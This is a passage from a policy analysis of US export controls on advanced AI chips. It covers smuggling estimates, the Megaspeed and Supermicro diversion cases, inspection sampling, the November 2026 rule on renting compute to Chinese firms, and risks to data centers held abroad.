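All of these arrangements depend on somebody being able to check them. In fiscal 2023, BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide, covering every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. That year it had one export control officer for both Southeast Asia and Australia. The work has grown since then. BIS imposed license requirements on four Southeast Asian countries in November 2026, and it expected the January rule alone to bring about 100 more license applications a year.

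A rough calculation gives a sense of what one officer can do. Take the same random sample of 300 chips that would probably expose tampering with 1% of a large site. If finding a chip, opening the tray and comparing the serial number takes ten minutes, the job takes:

300 × 10 minutes = 50 hours

At about six working days per site, an officer with 200 working days a year could inspect 33 sites, but would have no time left for travel, paperwork or the harder task of going through customer accounts. The operator would also have to shut down equipment to let the officer reach many of the chips.

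Hired auditors could multiply this capacity, and the 2024 program already listed third-party monitoring among the security measures an applicant might describe. An auditor paid by the operator has a reason to be lenient, so BIS would need to choose the auditors or check a sample of their work. More staff would help either way, but inspectors cannot enter a building if the host state refuses.

### What the operator can see and what the operator can't hold

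Facility controls can draw on the operator's knowledge of its customers, which no chip design comes close to matching. The operator has their contracts, payments and login records, and can often tell a bank's fraud detection from a three-month training run. A rule about who may use a chip has to involve someone with this kind of information. The operator can also make exceptions, such as letting a hospital whose paperwork is late keep its account for another week, which a chip with an expired usage license wouldn't allow.

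These controls also require no changes to a chip's hardware or firmware, so a new license condition can cover an H100 from 2023 as easily as a chip that has not shipped yet.

Governments can change the terms just as easily. In November 2026 BIS told data centers already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies that they had 90 days to get a license. BIS could not threaten to stop chips that were already installed, so it said that data centers that didn't get one would "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of those earlier deployments contestable, so some operators may fight the new terms. Easy revision also hurts honest companies. An operator that spent early 2025 preparing for the Diffusion Rule learned two days before the deadline that the work had been unnecessary.

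Once the chips leave the building, only the legal duty goes with them, and it is useful only if BIS can find the new holder. An operator could also get around the controls without moving the chips, by selling the whole company. If a Chinese group bought a Malaysian operator, the same legal entity would still hold the chips. New shipments would need a license because of the parent's headquarters, but it is less clear whether the sale itself would count as a transfer of the chips already there. A careful license would require BIS's consent to any change of ownership, though enforcement would again depend on what the new owner still wanted from the United States.

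The host state can avoid these controls most easily, by refusing to admit another government's inspectors. Many states would object to foreign officials reading local companies' customer records, regardless of their views on smuggling. If Malaysia refused entry, BIS could stop further shipments to Johor, but the chips already there would keep running.

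## Resale and smuggling: what each kind of control catches

Chips change hands both lawfully and illegally, and nobody has an exact count of how many smugglers have taken into China.

### How many chips have reached China

The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI, is that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (90% range). The median of 660,000 is about a third of China's total AI computing power, and at the top of the range smuggled chips would make up more than half. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, so it leaves out chips abroad that Chinese customers rent.

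A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer. Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled at both points, since the two estimates should roughly agree.

To estimate diversion, it added up allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The median estimate was 530,000.

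The paper based its resale estimate on dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers can advertise. It multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

The largest uncertainty in the diversion estimate is how much smuggling never comes to light. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about 25%, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Suppose that 140,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really did reach China. The total then depends almost entirely on the detection rate:

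| Share detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 million |
| 25% | 560,000 |
| 80% | 175,000 |

Epoch AI based the 25% partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The comparison is reasonable, because catching a repeat offender in any of these crimes can expose years of earlier dealings. But there is no direct evidence that chip smugglers get caught about as often as tax cheats.

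Other estimates are similar, though they are not independent of one another. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone and a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000 chips, but Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS. The newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate also started from the CNAS figure.

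C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, studied how restricted chips reach China rather than how many do. In Chinese government records covering about six months, it found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts with little-known suppliers. In trade data, it found another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' price of about $30,000 per chip, those shipments would amount to fewer than 500 chips. The findings are good evidence of the routes but weak evidence of the total, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the problem.

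Two cases account for 89% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in public smuggling allegations. Epoch AI attributes about 141,000 to the Supermicro case and 111,000 to Megaspeed.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company, founded in 2023, with chips in Malaysian data centers. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and catalogued equipment containing about 86,000 chips, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

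That gap doesn't prove smuggling. Some chips could have been in transit or in a warehouse, and any that arrived after Nvidia's visits would look missing. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but didn't say how many chips it found. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 chips went to China.

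The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, US agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore is also investigating the company and six people. However, its police found too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

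The imports continued after Nvidia's ban. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed brought in at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after the ban began. Stanciuc also reports that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through server makers, and that Bloomberg found the count 50,000 too low. This shortfall is separate from the 50,000 chips missing from the site checks.

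In late November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, adds that a company called Shuoyao had pledged a rack of GB300 chips as security for a loan. Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte. Shuoyao describes its dealings with Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation. Even if the report is right, a prosecutor would still have to prove who moved the restricted chips from Gigabyte to Shanghai.

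Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and he accepted that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. He thinks diversion happens further down the supply chain, after other companies have built Nvidia's chips into computers (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

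Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public about the risk of diversion. According to Prokerala's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026), Huang said Nvidia's teams had visited the Malaysian sites and found no evidence of diversion, but some equipment was still in boxes. His defense concerns what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if the chips are in China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed when Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. That was sensible, but it didn't affect the chips Megaspeed already held.

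### Supermicro

The Supermicro case has gone further in court. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that the scheme began around October 2023 and involved about $2.5 billion of technology, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

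Prosecutors say the servers went to a pass-through company that could not store or use so many, and that brokers moved most of them on to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly identifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumes in its model that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers got there.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes false documents and dummy servers meant to mislead inspectors. In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer went to check servers that were supposedly in storage. Prosecutors say the real servers were already in China and that Sun helped set up the dummies and lied to the officer.

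Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain unproven. Liaw denies them, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and the Justice Department described Chang as a fugitive in March. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

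### Ten serial numbers

A gap as large as the one at Megaspeed is easy to detect with the right list. Suppose 50,000 of 136,000 chips are gone, and an inspector draws a serial number at random from the import records. The chance that the chip is on site is 86,000 ÷ 136,000, or about 63%. The chance of finding all ten chips in a sample of ten is:

(86,000 ÷ 136,000)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1%

At ten minutes per chip, that check takes less than two hours, and the inspector should expect three or four of the ten to be missing. Smaller gaps need larger samples:

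| Share of chips missing | Serial numbers needed for a 95% chance of noticing |
|---|---|
| 37%, as in this example | 7 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

An inspector can detect a missing chip by its serial number only if the number comes from a list that includes that chip. If the inspector picks ten chips from the racks, or from an inventory the operator wrote after chips were removed, all ten will be there. The chip maker's records can also be incomplete. If they omit 50,000 chips, the inspector can't use them to detect that any of those chips are missing. Customs records may describe only machines and their value, so the inspector would also need the server makers' records to match each machine to the chips inside it.

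The inspector also has to examine the actual chips. Dummy servers with copied labels would pass a check of the labels alone, so the inspector could ask the operator to switch on the sampled machines and have their chips sign a reply. That would be inconvenient in a warehouse but manageable for ten machines. If the operator refuses to open a box, as Huang says Megaspeed seemed to do, the inspector should count the chips inside as not found.

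An inspector with good records and free entry can discover in an afternoon that many chips are missing. Finding them is much harder, because a serial number identifies the factory and the first importer but not the current holder. CNAS reports that Chinese sellers use several distributors and foreign shell companies, and relabel shipments as tea or toys. US investigators need records from each of these companies, often in countries where they have no authority.

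Investigators depend on evidence that smugglers leave behind. C4ADS used procurement and trade records, and the rack in Shanghai became publicly known after somebody pledged it as collateral for a loan. Insiders could be a better source, because even a careful smuggler needs brokers, drivers and technicians. CNAS recommends paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial crimes. CNAS estimates that the commission's program has helped collect $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties since 2011. It calculates that smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million, compared with BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million.

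### One chip from the factory to Shenzhen

A simplified example shows when each control would have an effect. A server maker sells a rack to a Malaysian cloud company that is a front for smugglers. The rack reaches a warehouse on January 5. A broker collects it on February 10 and sends it through Hong Kong under a false label. On March 1, a buyer in Shenzhen switches it on.

Suppose BIS requires an export license for the sale, and inspectors visit six months after delivery. Each chip must also respond to a location check within 60 days of delivery, and it can't run without a usage license that must be renewed every 30 days.

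| Step | Export license | Site inspection | Location verification | Expiring usage license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The front company orders the rack | Stops the sale if BIS recognizes the front | A visit before shipping may show a building with too little power | No effect | No effect |
| The rack sits in a warehouse from January 5 | Records where it should be | Would find it, if someone opened the boxes | No reply, and none due until March 6 | The chip can't run until someone loads a license |
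| The broker takes it on February 10 | Makes the transfer illegal but doesn't reveal it | Would find a gap or a dummy from this day on | No reply, because the chip is off | No effect while the chip is off |
| It crosses the border | Gives officials who open the crate a reason to seize it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| It starts work in Shenzhen on March 1 | Gives prosecutors a case if they find the sellers | Reveals the gap in July | A missed deadline on March 6 starts an inquiry | Stops the chip, unless the front company supplies licenses |

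The export license is the only one of these controls that can stop a sale before the rack leaves the supplier, but it depends on BIS knowing who the buyer is. Until November 19, 2026, a sale to Malaysia generally required a license only if the buyer had a Chinese parent, so the buyer's ownership mattered. C4ADS describes a network of owners behind Megaspeed, some of whom may have ties to China.

In this example, location verification flags the chip four months before the inspection does, but still five days after the chip starts work. The flag shows only that the chip has never reported. If the front company had installed the chip first, regular checks would have detected its absence soon after someone unplugged it. A smuggler can therefore delay detection by leaving the chip in its box until it reaches the buyer.

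Both real cases involved unopened or stored equipment. Huang says Megaspeed seemed unwilling to open some boxes, and the dummies in the Supermicro case stood in for servers supposedly in storage. Long storage is suspicious because it is expensive. The GB300s that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 cost about $45,000 each. If a chip is useful for five years, each idle month wastes about $750 per chip, or $13 million for the whole shipment. Honest companies sometimes wait months for power or a finished building, so a 60-day deadline would need exceptions, which smugglers would also request.

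The usage license is the only control in the table that could stop the chip after it reached Shenzhen. But if the license names only the chip, the front company can keep applying for renewals and send the license files to the buyer. The issuer would have no reason to refuse until an inspection or a missed location check exposed the company. If the July inspection exposed it, the chip's last license would expire by early August, provided the issuer had issued one license at a time. A region lock would mostly prevent this scheme, because the chip would have to prove it was still near Malaysia.

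Only the license and the inspection resemble controls that governments have used against smugglers. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence performs some of the functions of location verification, but Huang told the senators that some customers or countries might not accept it.

### Lawful resale

Many resales do not involve smuggling. A cloud company that replaces its H100s may sell the old ones to a university or a smaller competitor. A control that treats every change of owner as diversion would make those chips hard to sell.

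The second owner first needs legal permission to receive the chips. The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers transfers within the five countries as well as exports to them, so a Malaysian company may need a US license to sell used chips to another company in Malaysia. The exemption for US-headquartered buyers also applies to these sales, but Morrison Foerster notes that the transferor must report them. In a local resale, the transferor is the seller, which may be a small firm that has never dealt with BIS.

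When a chip with chip-borne controls is resold, the register of chips must also show the new owner and address. Otherwise the chip may appear missing from its old site, and the issuer may refuse to renew its usage license. Before paying, a buyer could also request a signed reply from the chip and check the register to see whether the seller is the recorded owner. This check would make it harder to sell diverted chips as legitimate.

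CNAS proposes that BIS use its existing powers to require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, reexported or sold to a new owner. The seller is well placed to file that notice because it knows the buyer and the date. But a dishonest seller could invent a buyer, and even an honest seller has little reason to correct mistakes after being paid. The buyer has more reason to keep the record accurate if its chip would otherwise stop working. A sensible rule would have the seller report the sale and the buyer confirm it with a signed reply from the chip at its new address. The seller would remain responsible until that reply arrived.

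The register would also have to follow chips through repairs and defaults. According to Stanciuc, Commerce has let Nvidia send Megaspeed parts and replacement components even though the sales ban remains in place. When a replacement chip arrives, someone has to add it to the register and account for the broken one, or a smuggler could report working chips as scrap. A lender that repossesses a rack after a default also becomes a second owner. It would need permission both to take the chips and to sell them, so a careful bank would settle both questions before making the loan.

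## Renting chips across a border

A company in Shenzhen that can't import AI chips can rent them instead. It opens an account with a cloud operator in Johor, sends its code and data over the internet, and downloads the results. Suppose it rents 2,000 H100s. A landmark server in Singapore challenges the chips and gets prompt, signed replies. Attestation confirms that they are genuine and run Nvidia's firmware. An inspector who picks ten serial numbers from the import records finds all ten chips in the racks. If the chips need usage licenses, the issuer renews them, because the registered owner is running the chips at the registered address. Every check is accurate, but the Shenzhen company still has the computing power that US export controls aim to keep from it.

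Renting chips across a border was generally legal until November 2026, because BIS didn't treat renting out computing power as an export. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, and took a similar view of software. Letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export if the foreigner couldn't download it.

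The operator is the natural party to control rentals because its records show which customer is using which chips. It can also suspend a Shenzhen company's account while leaving the chips running for everyone else. The chip holds none of this customer information, because the server's CPU sends it work in the same form no matter who is paying.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. The rule regulates the supply of chips rather than treating rental as an export. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an advanced chip needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a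 country under a US arms embargo. In practice that mostly means Chinese companies, including their subsidiaries in places like Singapore. BIS will decide license applications case by case.

"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. An operator or supplier therefore can't protect itself by not asking who the customers are.

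The test applies to the data center as a whole. According to Morrison Foerster, once a site provides more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers, a supplier needs a license to send it more advanced chips, apparently even if those chips are for a Malaysian bank. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider serving Chinese customers from separate facilities. The rule also lacks the usual exception for foreign-made products with a small share of American content, so a chip built into a Taiwanese server is still covered.

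An operator might buy chips to serve European customers and rent them to a Chinese company two years later. That change of use counts as a transfer, so whoever makes the change, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must then get a license.

Operators that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The comment period ends on January 19, so they may have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the terms.

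The rule separately requires licenses for advanced chips going to five countries that BIS considers unusually risky for diversion. The two requirements are easy to confuse:

| | Chinese customers | Five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Overseas data centers in any country | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, plus any country the Commerce Secretary adds |
| What triggers it | Significant computing power for the companies described above | Any export, reexport or local transfer of an advanced chip |
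| Main exception | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | Recipients with a US headquarters or US ultimate parent, subject to reporting |

The US exception requires monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exception doesn't cover the first requirement, so an American operator in Johor can receive chips without a license but needs one if it will use them at a site that rents more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies.

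The rule depends on an export or a transfer abroad, so it doesn't obviously cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. A bill from Representative Michael Lawler, which has passed the House, would extend export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

BIS defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which means the TPP of all the relevant chips added together. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, about 15,800:

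12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Newer chips reach the threshold sooner. When a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the export rules use the length that gives the highest TPP. For each chip in its GB300 systems, Nvidia publishes a speed of about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP  
12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

Those 200 chips are less powerful for many training jobs than this suggests, because training often uses numbers with more bits. On 16-bit numbers, a GB300 is only about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 200 of them do the work of about 500 H100s. A fixed TPP threshold therefore becomes somewhat stricter as chip makers focus more on 4-bit speed.

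Two hundred GB300s fit in three racks and draw well under a megawatt. Malaysia's trade minister puts the combined maximum demand of the country's 117 data centers at about 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*), an average of about 200 megawatts each. A customer could therefore pass the threshold without visibly changing a site's electricity use. BIS will need the operator's account records to find such a customer.

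The threshold is still small compared with the largest training runs. Meta used 16,000 H100s for Llama 3, and 759 H100s, the most a customer could rent without exceeding the threshold, would need more than three years to match 54 days of that work:

16,000 × 54 days ÷ 759 ≈ 1,140 days

That is too slow for a company trying to keep up with the leading AI developers. But 759 H100s are plenty for training smaller models, testing new methods or running a finished model for many users.

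The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. This stops an operator from splitting one large cluster among several buildings and counting each separately. It is less clear whether BIS would add together the computing power used by separate customers, because its explanation of the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Three unrelated Chinese customers with 300 H100s each would exceed the threshold together but not separately. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on both the threshold and how BIS adds up computing power.

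### What the operator has to check

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers. An operator has to find out who the customer is, who owns it and how much computing power it uses.

The operator can start with the checks a bank makes when a business opens an account. It can collect registration papers, compare the directors' names with US blacklists, and confirm that payments come from an account in the company's name. Login records can later reveal a false identity. If a customer registered in Dubai logs in mostly from Shenzhen, the operator should ask why. A login from Dubai is only weak evidence that the customer is there, because customers can hide their location by connecting through a computer in another country.

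Ownership is harder to establish because a company register may list only the immediate shareholders. If the customer belongs to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, the operator has to find out who owns that company, and so on up to the ultimate parent. The due diligence covers any direct or indirect ownership or control from China, but the license requirement depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. So an operator could find a Chinese shareholder with a 30% stake and still not know whether it needs a license.

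To check how much computing power a customer rents, the operator needs to keep allocation records as well as bills, because a monthly bill can hide a large temporary cluster. A customer that uses 750 H100s for 30 days runs up 540,000 chip-hours, and so does one that uses 1,500 H100s for 15 days. Only the second, at almost 24 million TPP, exceeds the threshold. Since TPP measures speed, it makes sense to check the largest number of chips a customer has at any one time.

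The rule covers indirect access, so an operator that rents 2,000 chips to a Singapore reseller needs to know who the reseller's customers are. The reseller may refuse to say, because the operator could then approach those customers itself. A contract could require the reseller to disclose only large customers and those with Chinese owners, but the operator would need some way to audit the disclosures.

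The exception for recommender systems also requires the operator to know what the customer does with the chips. A Chinese online shop could rent chips to recommend products and use some of the chips to train a language model. Both jobs can keep a large cluster busy, so the operator may not be able to tell them apart by measuring power use. If the customer uses confidential computing, the operator can't read its code or data either, and may have little more to rely on than the customer's written promise.

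Operators also lose revenue when a check leads them to turn a customer away. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s bring in about $13 million a year. An operator with a half-empty building and no plans to expand may prefer to check customers less carefully.

### Shell companies and divided orders

A company can evade the checks without technical skill by renting through shell companies with clean ownership records. Suppose a Shenzhen company pays local residents to register four companies in Singapore and Malaysia, and each rents 700 H100s from the same operator. On paper none of the four is Chinese, so the threshold doesn't seem to apply, but the Shenzhen company is renting 2,800 chips through them, almost four times the limit.

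The operator has a fair chance of noticing that the four companies are connected. They might pay from related accounts, use identical software or start work at the same moment. If they are training one model together, their machines have to exchange large amounts of data, which the operator can see on its own network even if it can't read the contents. A careful operator would look for these signs before renting out a large cluster, when it is easiest to refuse.

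Dividing the order among different providers removes most of the signs and may be legal. A Chinese company could openly rent 759 H100s from each of 22 unconnected operators and have more chips than Meta used for Llama 3, without any operator exceeding the threshold. If the customer connected the sites to work as one, they might count as linked data centers, but the license requirement depends on knowledge that an operator unaware of the other sites would lack.

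The distance between sites limits what the customer could do with these chips. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and connections between cities are far slower than those inside a data center. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site work longer before it shares its results, but coordinating 22 sites would still be difficult. Running a finished model across many sites is much easier, because each site can use its own copy to serve different users. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, but the rule's threshold is better suited to limiting training.

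BIS could address divided orders by requiring operators to report every large Chinese customer, including those below the threshold, and adding up each customer's orders. That would work against a company that orders under its own name but would do little about one that uses 22 shell companies. Host states might also object to their operators sending customer lists to the US government.

### What the chip could add

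A chip could record how much computation it performs and periodically sign the total with its private key. These signed records would let an inspector check the operator's accounts more precisely than a power meter would, and they would be much harder to forge than a spreadsheet. The H100 can't reliably provide such records because its owner can access the activity counters.

A signed total still doesn't identify the customer, so a stronger design would tie each usage license to a named customer. The customer would register with the license issuer and receive a key, and the chip would accept only jobs signed with that key. The issuer could then add up one customer's licenses across every operator, which would expose the company renting openly from 22 providers. This is the most useful way a chip-borne control could help with remote rental, because no operator could do it alone.

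This approach would require a lot of administration. Cloud customers start and stop jobs all day and sometimes share a chip, so the issuer would have to supply licenses quickly enough to avoid delaying them. The issuer would also learn which companies were expanding and when, information that competitors would value. Exempting customers below a size threshold could reduce the burden, but it would again give large customers a reason to divide their orders.

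Even then, the chip would only be checking a key. A shell company can register for a key as easily as it can open a cloud account, so somebody still has to investigate its owners. A genuine Singapore company could also run jobs for a Chinese client under its own name, or train a model and send the finished weights to Shenzhen. In both cases, the chip would record the right customer and the right amount of work, but it could not detect who paid for the work or where the results went.

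### The dispute over the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with controls on physical shipments. The argument is strong because a Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor already needed a US license to receive advanced chips but could rent the same chips from a nearby operator without one. Lawler made a similar case to Congress, calling cloud access "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions.

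There is also a case for leaving some chip rental unrestricted. An operator can close an account the day after it discovers a problem, but nobody can recall a chip that is already in Shenzhen. If the rule drives customers from rented chips to smuggled ones, the United States will have less influence over them. The rule could also push customers toward Chinese chips, which would give Chinese chip makers more revenue. BIS can limit these effects by granting licenses to low-risk customers, but case-by-case review makes it hard for an operator to predict who will qualify.

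The size of the trade is uncertain. BIS didn't quantify the computing power involved, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), and the best-known estimate of smuggled chips excludes rented ones. A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already contracted in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the rule. The former manager said operators may have reserved half of their contracted electricity for Chinese clients, partly to lock in the price. This is one person's guess, and reserved electricity is a poor measure of how many chips are rented.

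Mustaffa reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of Malaysia's approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion). Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled. That report appeared on November 13, three days before BIS released the rule, so the rule itself can't have caused the delays, though lenders may have expected something like it. Samuel Tan, a property consultant, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. He expects projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers to have the most trouble raising money.

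The law firm Morrison Foerster expects the rule to have major implications for a broad set of companies and advises them to consider raising concerns with BIS. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had never seen that happen with a BIS rule. Companies' questions may be harder to answer as a result, because BIS still has to interpret the text and process the applications.

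China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). The host states were more accommodating. Singapore's government said it does not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). But his government was also asking Washington to clarify the restrictions, and planned to notify the 117 approved projects once it officially received the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

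Malaysia has since shown how a host state can strengthen these checks. When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities on November 24, Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment authority tell data centers not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. An operator that never plans to buy another American chip can ignore BIS more easily than it can ignore its own government. But the instruction covers only those seven entities. For any other Chinese customer, the operator has to work out for itself what the US rule requires.

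## When a host state seizes a data center

A government that can order its data centers to turn away Megaspeed can also order them to hand over their chips. Because the chips wouldn't have to move, the state would get a working cluster with its power, cooling and network already connected, whereas a smuggler gets only the hardware.

### Takeover, capture, attack and cutoff

A data center abroad faces four political dangers. In a takeover, the host state sends in police or officials and runs the site for itself. In a capture, an invading army takes the site from both the host state and the operator. An attack damages the site, so nobody can use it. In a cutoff, the supplier state stops supporting a host that bought its chips lawfully, perhaps because of an unrelated dispute.

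| Danger | Facility-bound controls | Chip-borne controls |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by the host state | The state commands the guards and the operator's staff, and can keep inspectors out | Usage licenses run out. Location checks and attestation work only if the state lets the replies through |
| Capture by an invader | The same controls fail, along with the host state's own laws and police | The same, and licenses also limit chips that the invader ships home |
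| Attack | Guards and account systems may be lost with the building | Surviving chips still need license renewals |
| Cutoff by the supplier state | Most keep working, but American staff may have to leave | The license issuer can stop the chips |

Location checks add little in a takeover, because everyone already knows where the chips are. Attestation can confirm that a chip still runs approved firmware, but not that the operator's managers are still in charge. A usage license would restrain the new holder most, but no AI chip on sale has one that enforces export rules, so today's chips would keep running for anyone who could power, cool and repair them.

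A takeover might also be secret. The host state could leave the managers in place, order them to run its jobs and forbid them to tell anyone. Inspectors might notice on their next visit, but the issuer would keep renewing the licenses until it learned that something was wrong, so the licenses would not limit the host state before then.

### The Gulf in 2026

There is no public record of a state seizing a data center in the Persian Gulf region, but Iran has attacked data centers there. On March 1, 2026, drones damaged three Amazon sites, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, which called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider. Two of Amazon's three availability zones in the UAE went offline. These are separate groups of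 data centers, and customers spread their systems across them so that a fire or power failure in one won't stop everything. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two at once defeated the standard backup plans.

Iran reportedly struck Amazon's Bahrain operations again around the start of April, a day after its Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies, according to *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). More missiles hit the Bahrain sites in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. By mid-September Amazon had been unable to restore its Bahrain facility or one of the UAE zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Amazon told customers in a notice, copied in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*,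 that it can't restore data held only in that UAE zone, though most had restarted elsewhere from backups or other surviving copies.

The attacks are good evidence of how long a data center can stay out of action, although the sites hit were not AI data centers (Landymore, 2026, *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*). If one of them had held licensed AI chips, licenses lasting a few days would have expired during a six-month outage, and someone would have had to carry renewals to the surviving machines by hand. Chips that an operator reports as destroyed may also have been smuggled out, so inspectors would have to count the chips in the wreckage.

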